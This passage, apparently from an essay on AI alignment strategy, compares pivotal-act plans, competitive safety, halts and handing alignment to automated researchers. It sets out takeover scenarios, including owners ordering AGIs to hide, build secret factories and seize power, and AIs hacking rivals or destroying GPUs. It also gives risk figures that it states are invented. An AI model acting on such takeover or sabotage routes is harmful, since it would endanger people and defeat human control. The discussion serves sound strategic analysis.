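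Carlsmith sets a lower standard, "adequately competitive" safety, which means that safety takes few enough extra resources that no one loses control of AI, given the competitors who actually exist. He adds that even reckless developers have reason to avoid losing control of their own AIs, so they may adopt a safety method if someone shares it. Whether a method meets this standard therefore depends on laws and rivals' beliefs as well as on the method itself. A method that takes 30 per cent more resources might be ruinous in an open race and unimportant under a treaty that binds everyone.

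### If nobody stops the others

Competitive, safe AI might still not be enough. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd assumes that developers can make AIs that do what their owners tell them. He thinks this is easier than giving AIs good values, and that people who run AGI projects will prefer it because they like power and like their own values somewhat better than everyone else's.

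Herd then argues that the first AGI probably won't perform a pivotal act. If progress is fairly slow, it won't be able to make tiny robots that melt GPUs. It would have to break into rivals' software and then monitor them for years, which could fail or escalate into a nuclear war. Its owners may also lack the nerve. So the number of AGIs that can improve themselves keeps growing, until someone tells theirs to hide, build hidden factories, become more intelligent and take over. Whoever moves first probably wins, so each owner has a reason to go first.

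None of the AIs in this story is misaligned in the ordinary sense, since each does what its owner asks. Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving that order. With nine owners, the number of countries with nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one gives it in a given year is about 9 per cent. With a hundred owners, it is about 63 per cent. Herd likewise thinks that humanity could survive with a handful of such AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

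In the discussion under his post, one reader saw a contradiction in the argument. To win, the first attack must stop everyone else from building an AGI later, but then it is a pivotal act and cannot be all that difficult. The reply was that an act can succeed and still be difficult. Decent people might put it off because it would be bloody, leaving it to the worst person who has an AGI. On that view, giving up on the pivotal act does not rule one out, and may only change who carries it out.

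Others doubted that attackers have such an advantage in anything except biology. One reader thought that more AGIs might make the world safer, because everyone else would be natural allies against an aggressor. That would be true of ordinary wars, which last long enough for allies to respond, but less so of an attack that is over before they know about it. Another reader expected each AGI to give its owner superhuman advice, including a warning if an order would lead to disaster.

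According to another comment, the number of systems is larger still, because anyone can easily turn an open-weight model trained to have good values into one that simply obeys, with little loss of ability. Counting only the models that careful developers release therefore gives too low a figure.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that nobody had offered a workable answer. He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, and have their AGI enforce it with as little force as possible. They would then use the AGI to work out how to give AI good values, and launch a sovereign AI before someone ruthless took control. Although this route starts with many AIs and no decisive act, it still leads to a pivotal act and then a friendly sovereign.

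### One trial or fifty

The number of systems affects how much risk each may carry. The figures that follow are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

Yudkowsky would accept odds of survival not much worse than 50 per cent from an AI that performed a pivotal act. If 50 per cent is the target, a single AI can have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. But if nobody stops others from being built, and five developers each build ten generations of dangerously powerful AI, there are 50 systems that could cause one. The risk each system can carry then depends on how their failures are related and on what happens after a failure.

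| Assumption | Risk each system may carry |
|---|---|
| One system, one trial | 50% |
| 50 systems, independent failures | about 1.4% |
| 50 systems, independent failures, defences contain nine in ten | about 14% |
| 50 systems that all fail together or not at all | 50% |

If 50 systems fail independently, an even chance that none of them fails requires (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.5, where *p* is each system's risk of failure. This gives a *p* of about 1.4 per cent, some 36 times stricter than the 50 per cent allowed for a single system. If defences contain nine failures in ten, each system may fail ten times as often. If all 50 systems share one method, and so succeed or fail together, there is only one trial and the allowance returns to 50 per cent.

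Real failures would be partly correlated. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that every developer relies on the same mistaken idea, which would be fatal whatever else happened. For a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome overall, about 71 per cent of the remaining cases would have to end well, so each system could add only about 0.7 per cent of further risk. Correlation should not reassure developers unless they know that the shared idea is sound, and a hundred successful models would not establish this if the flaw appears only above some level of capability.

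The developers would not be equally careful either. If four of the five kept the risk of catastrophe from each system at 0.1 per cent and the fifth kept it at 5 per cent, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. If the four careful developers were perfect, it would fall only to 40 per cent. In this case, improving the best developer's methods would do little to reduce the overall risk unless the worst developer adopted them.

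In the same calculation, the allowance falls from 14 per cent to just under 3 if defences contain half of the failures instead of nine-tenths. A political agreement that halves the number of dangerous generations roughly doubles the allowance, from 1.4 per cent to 2.7. This estimate leaves out any extra alignment research done in the meantime, which may matter more.

The comparison overstates the pivotal act's chances, because it counts only the chance that the AI behaves and assumes that a careful project with a long enough lead exists to use it. If the chance of such a project is only one in five, and the world is lost without one, then a 50 per cent chance that the AI behaves gives the plan a 10 per cent chance of success. Fifty independent systems could do equally well with a risk of 4.5 per cent each. The pivotal act sets a lower standard for its AI, but that doesn't make it more likely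 to work.

In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to the newer plans. It treats each generation as one trial, although a developer may run a model thousands of times with different safeguards before and after release. Later generations would also be more capable, so assuming a fixed chance of containing their failures is probably too optimistic. However, the count of trials would start only when AIs became able to cause a catastrophe.

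### Putting off the hard part

Nearly all these plans leave the alignment of a full superintelligence for later. The plan for a pivotal act did so openly, since it reserved coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a target for a project's second AI. A halt also postpones the problem, but without building a first AI. Even the plan for a friendly sovereign left open what humanity wants, because CEV was only a procedure for finding out.

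*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hopeful version of the plan to build AI researchers and hand the problem to them. People first build AIs that they can trust with arbitrarily broad powers, comparable to copies of the most trustworthy and competent people alive. They then direct these AIs to solve the remaining problems. The first step sets a high bar. The AIs would not have to be superintelligent, but they would have to be at least as reliable as an AI built to carry out a pivotal act, because people would be trusting them with everything.

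Carlsmith also argues for postponing part of the problem. He says people shouldn't try now to foresee every challenge in building the most powerful AI possible, when they could get help from a less powerful superintelligence that is trying its best. If that AI reports that it cannot find a safe way to go further, people will have to deal with that, but they would not have done better alone. He thinks the debate has been too attached to solving "the whole future" in advance.

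The plans differ in who inherits the problem and how long they have to solve it. After a successful pivotal act, people would inherit it, with no rivals and perhaps decades to work. Under a halt, they would have as long as governments kept their agreement. Automated researchers would inherit it in the middle of a race, with perhaps months between one generation of AI and the next, though they might think much faster than people. Passing the problem on to researchers with less time could make it harder to solve, even if they are cleverer.

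Postponement also has to end in a decision. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expects that using weaker AIs to align stronger ones would by default leave people with some evidence that the next system was safe, but not enough to be confident. They would then have to either gamble on releasing a superhuman AGI or block its release. Blocking it works only if they can also hold back everyone else, so a developer who begins with automated research may still need something like a halt at the end.

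The pivotal act avoided this problem by removing rivals before anyone had to decide about superintelligence, but it required people to trust a very powerful AI sooner. Which order is better depends on whether it would be easier to align an AI that can overpower its rivals or to keep those rivals waiting.

### Whose bar fell?

Giving up the pivotal act could have lowered the bar only for people who had accepted the idea. The companies that build the most capable models apparently never did. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Critch wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to espouse it, and that every successful research group he had talked to was unconvinced by the argument for it. He did not think it was a majority view even among the effective altruists and rationalists he knew.

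This is one person's impression, and a laboratory with such a plan would have had good reason to hide it because, as Critch explains, outsiders would react badly. His evidence is therefore much better on what the companies said and how they worked than on what every founder privately hoped. Some founders also wanted to be ahead when AGI arrived, though that is very different from planning to destroy their rivals' chips.

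The companies' later history doesn't fit the usual account either. Anthropic published the first capability thresholds in 2023, so the written standard did not replace an earlier one that required a pivotal AI. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing the danger of leaving the field to careless competitors. This did lower the company's bar, but the cause was competition between developers, which a pivotal act would have ended.

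MIRI accepted the plan for a pivotal act and did not lower its standard. When it lost hope of aligning an AI to carry out such an act, it called for a worldwide halt instead of settling for a less aligned AI. Christiano rejected pivotal acts, and his demand that safe AI be competitive was stricter in some ways than anything a pivotal act required. Dai had opposed MIRI's strategy for years before most of the newer plans existed.

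Carlsmith comes closer to the usual account, because he did lower his estimate of what people need to achieve by themselves. But he did so because of the prospect of help from AI, not because he lost faith in a decisive act.

A change in expectations about progress probably explains more. If AIs improve gradually, no project is likely to get far enough ahead to overpower the others, which counts against a pivotal act. Researchers can also use and learn from weaker systems along the way, so it is reasonable to start with a lower bar for capability. Christiano drew both conclusions in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Someone who came to expect gradual progress would give up on a pivotal act and accept the lower starting bar at the same time, without either change causing the other.

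Giving up the pivotal act did, by itself, change which research seems worth doing. Yudkowsky rejected methods that could not help align an AI able to shut down the world's GPUs, but a researcher who doesn't expect to need such an AI has no reason to apply that test. Christiano, for instance, thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds where alignment turns out to be easier than he fears, and in those worlds a method that gets people safely through the next few generations of AI may be very valuable.
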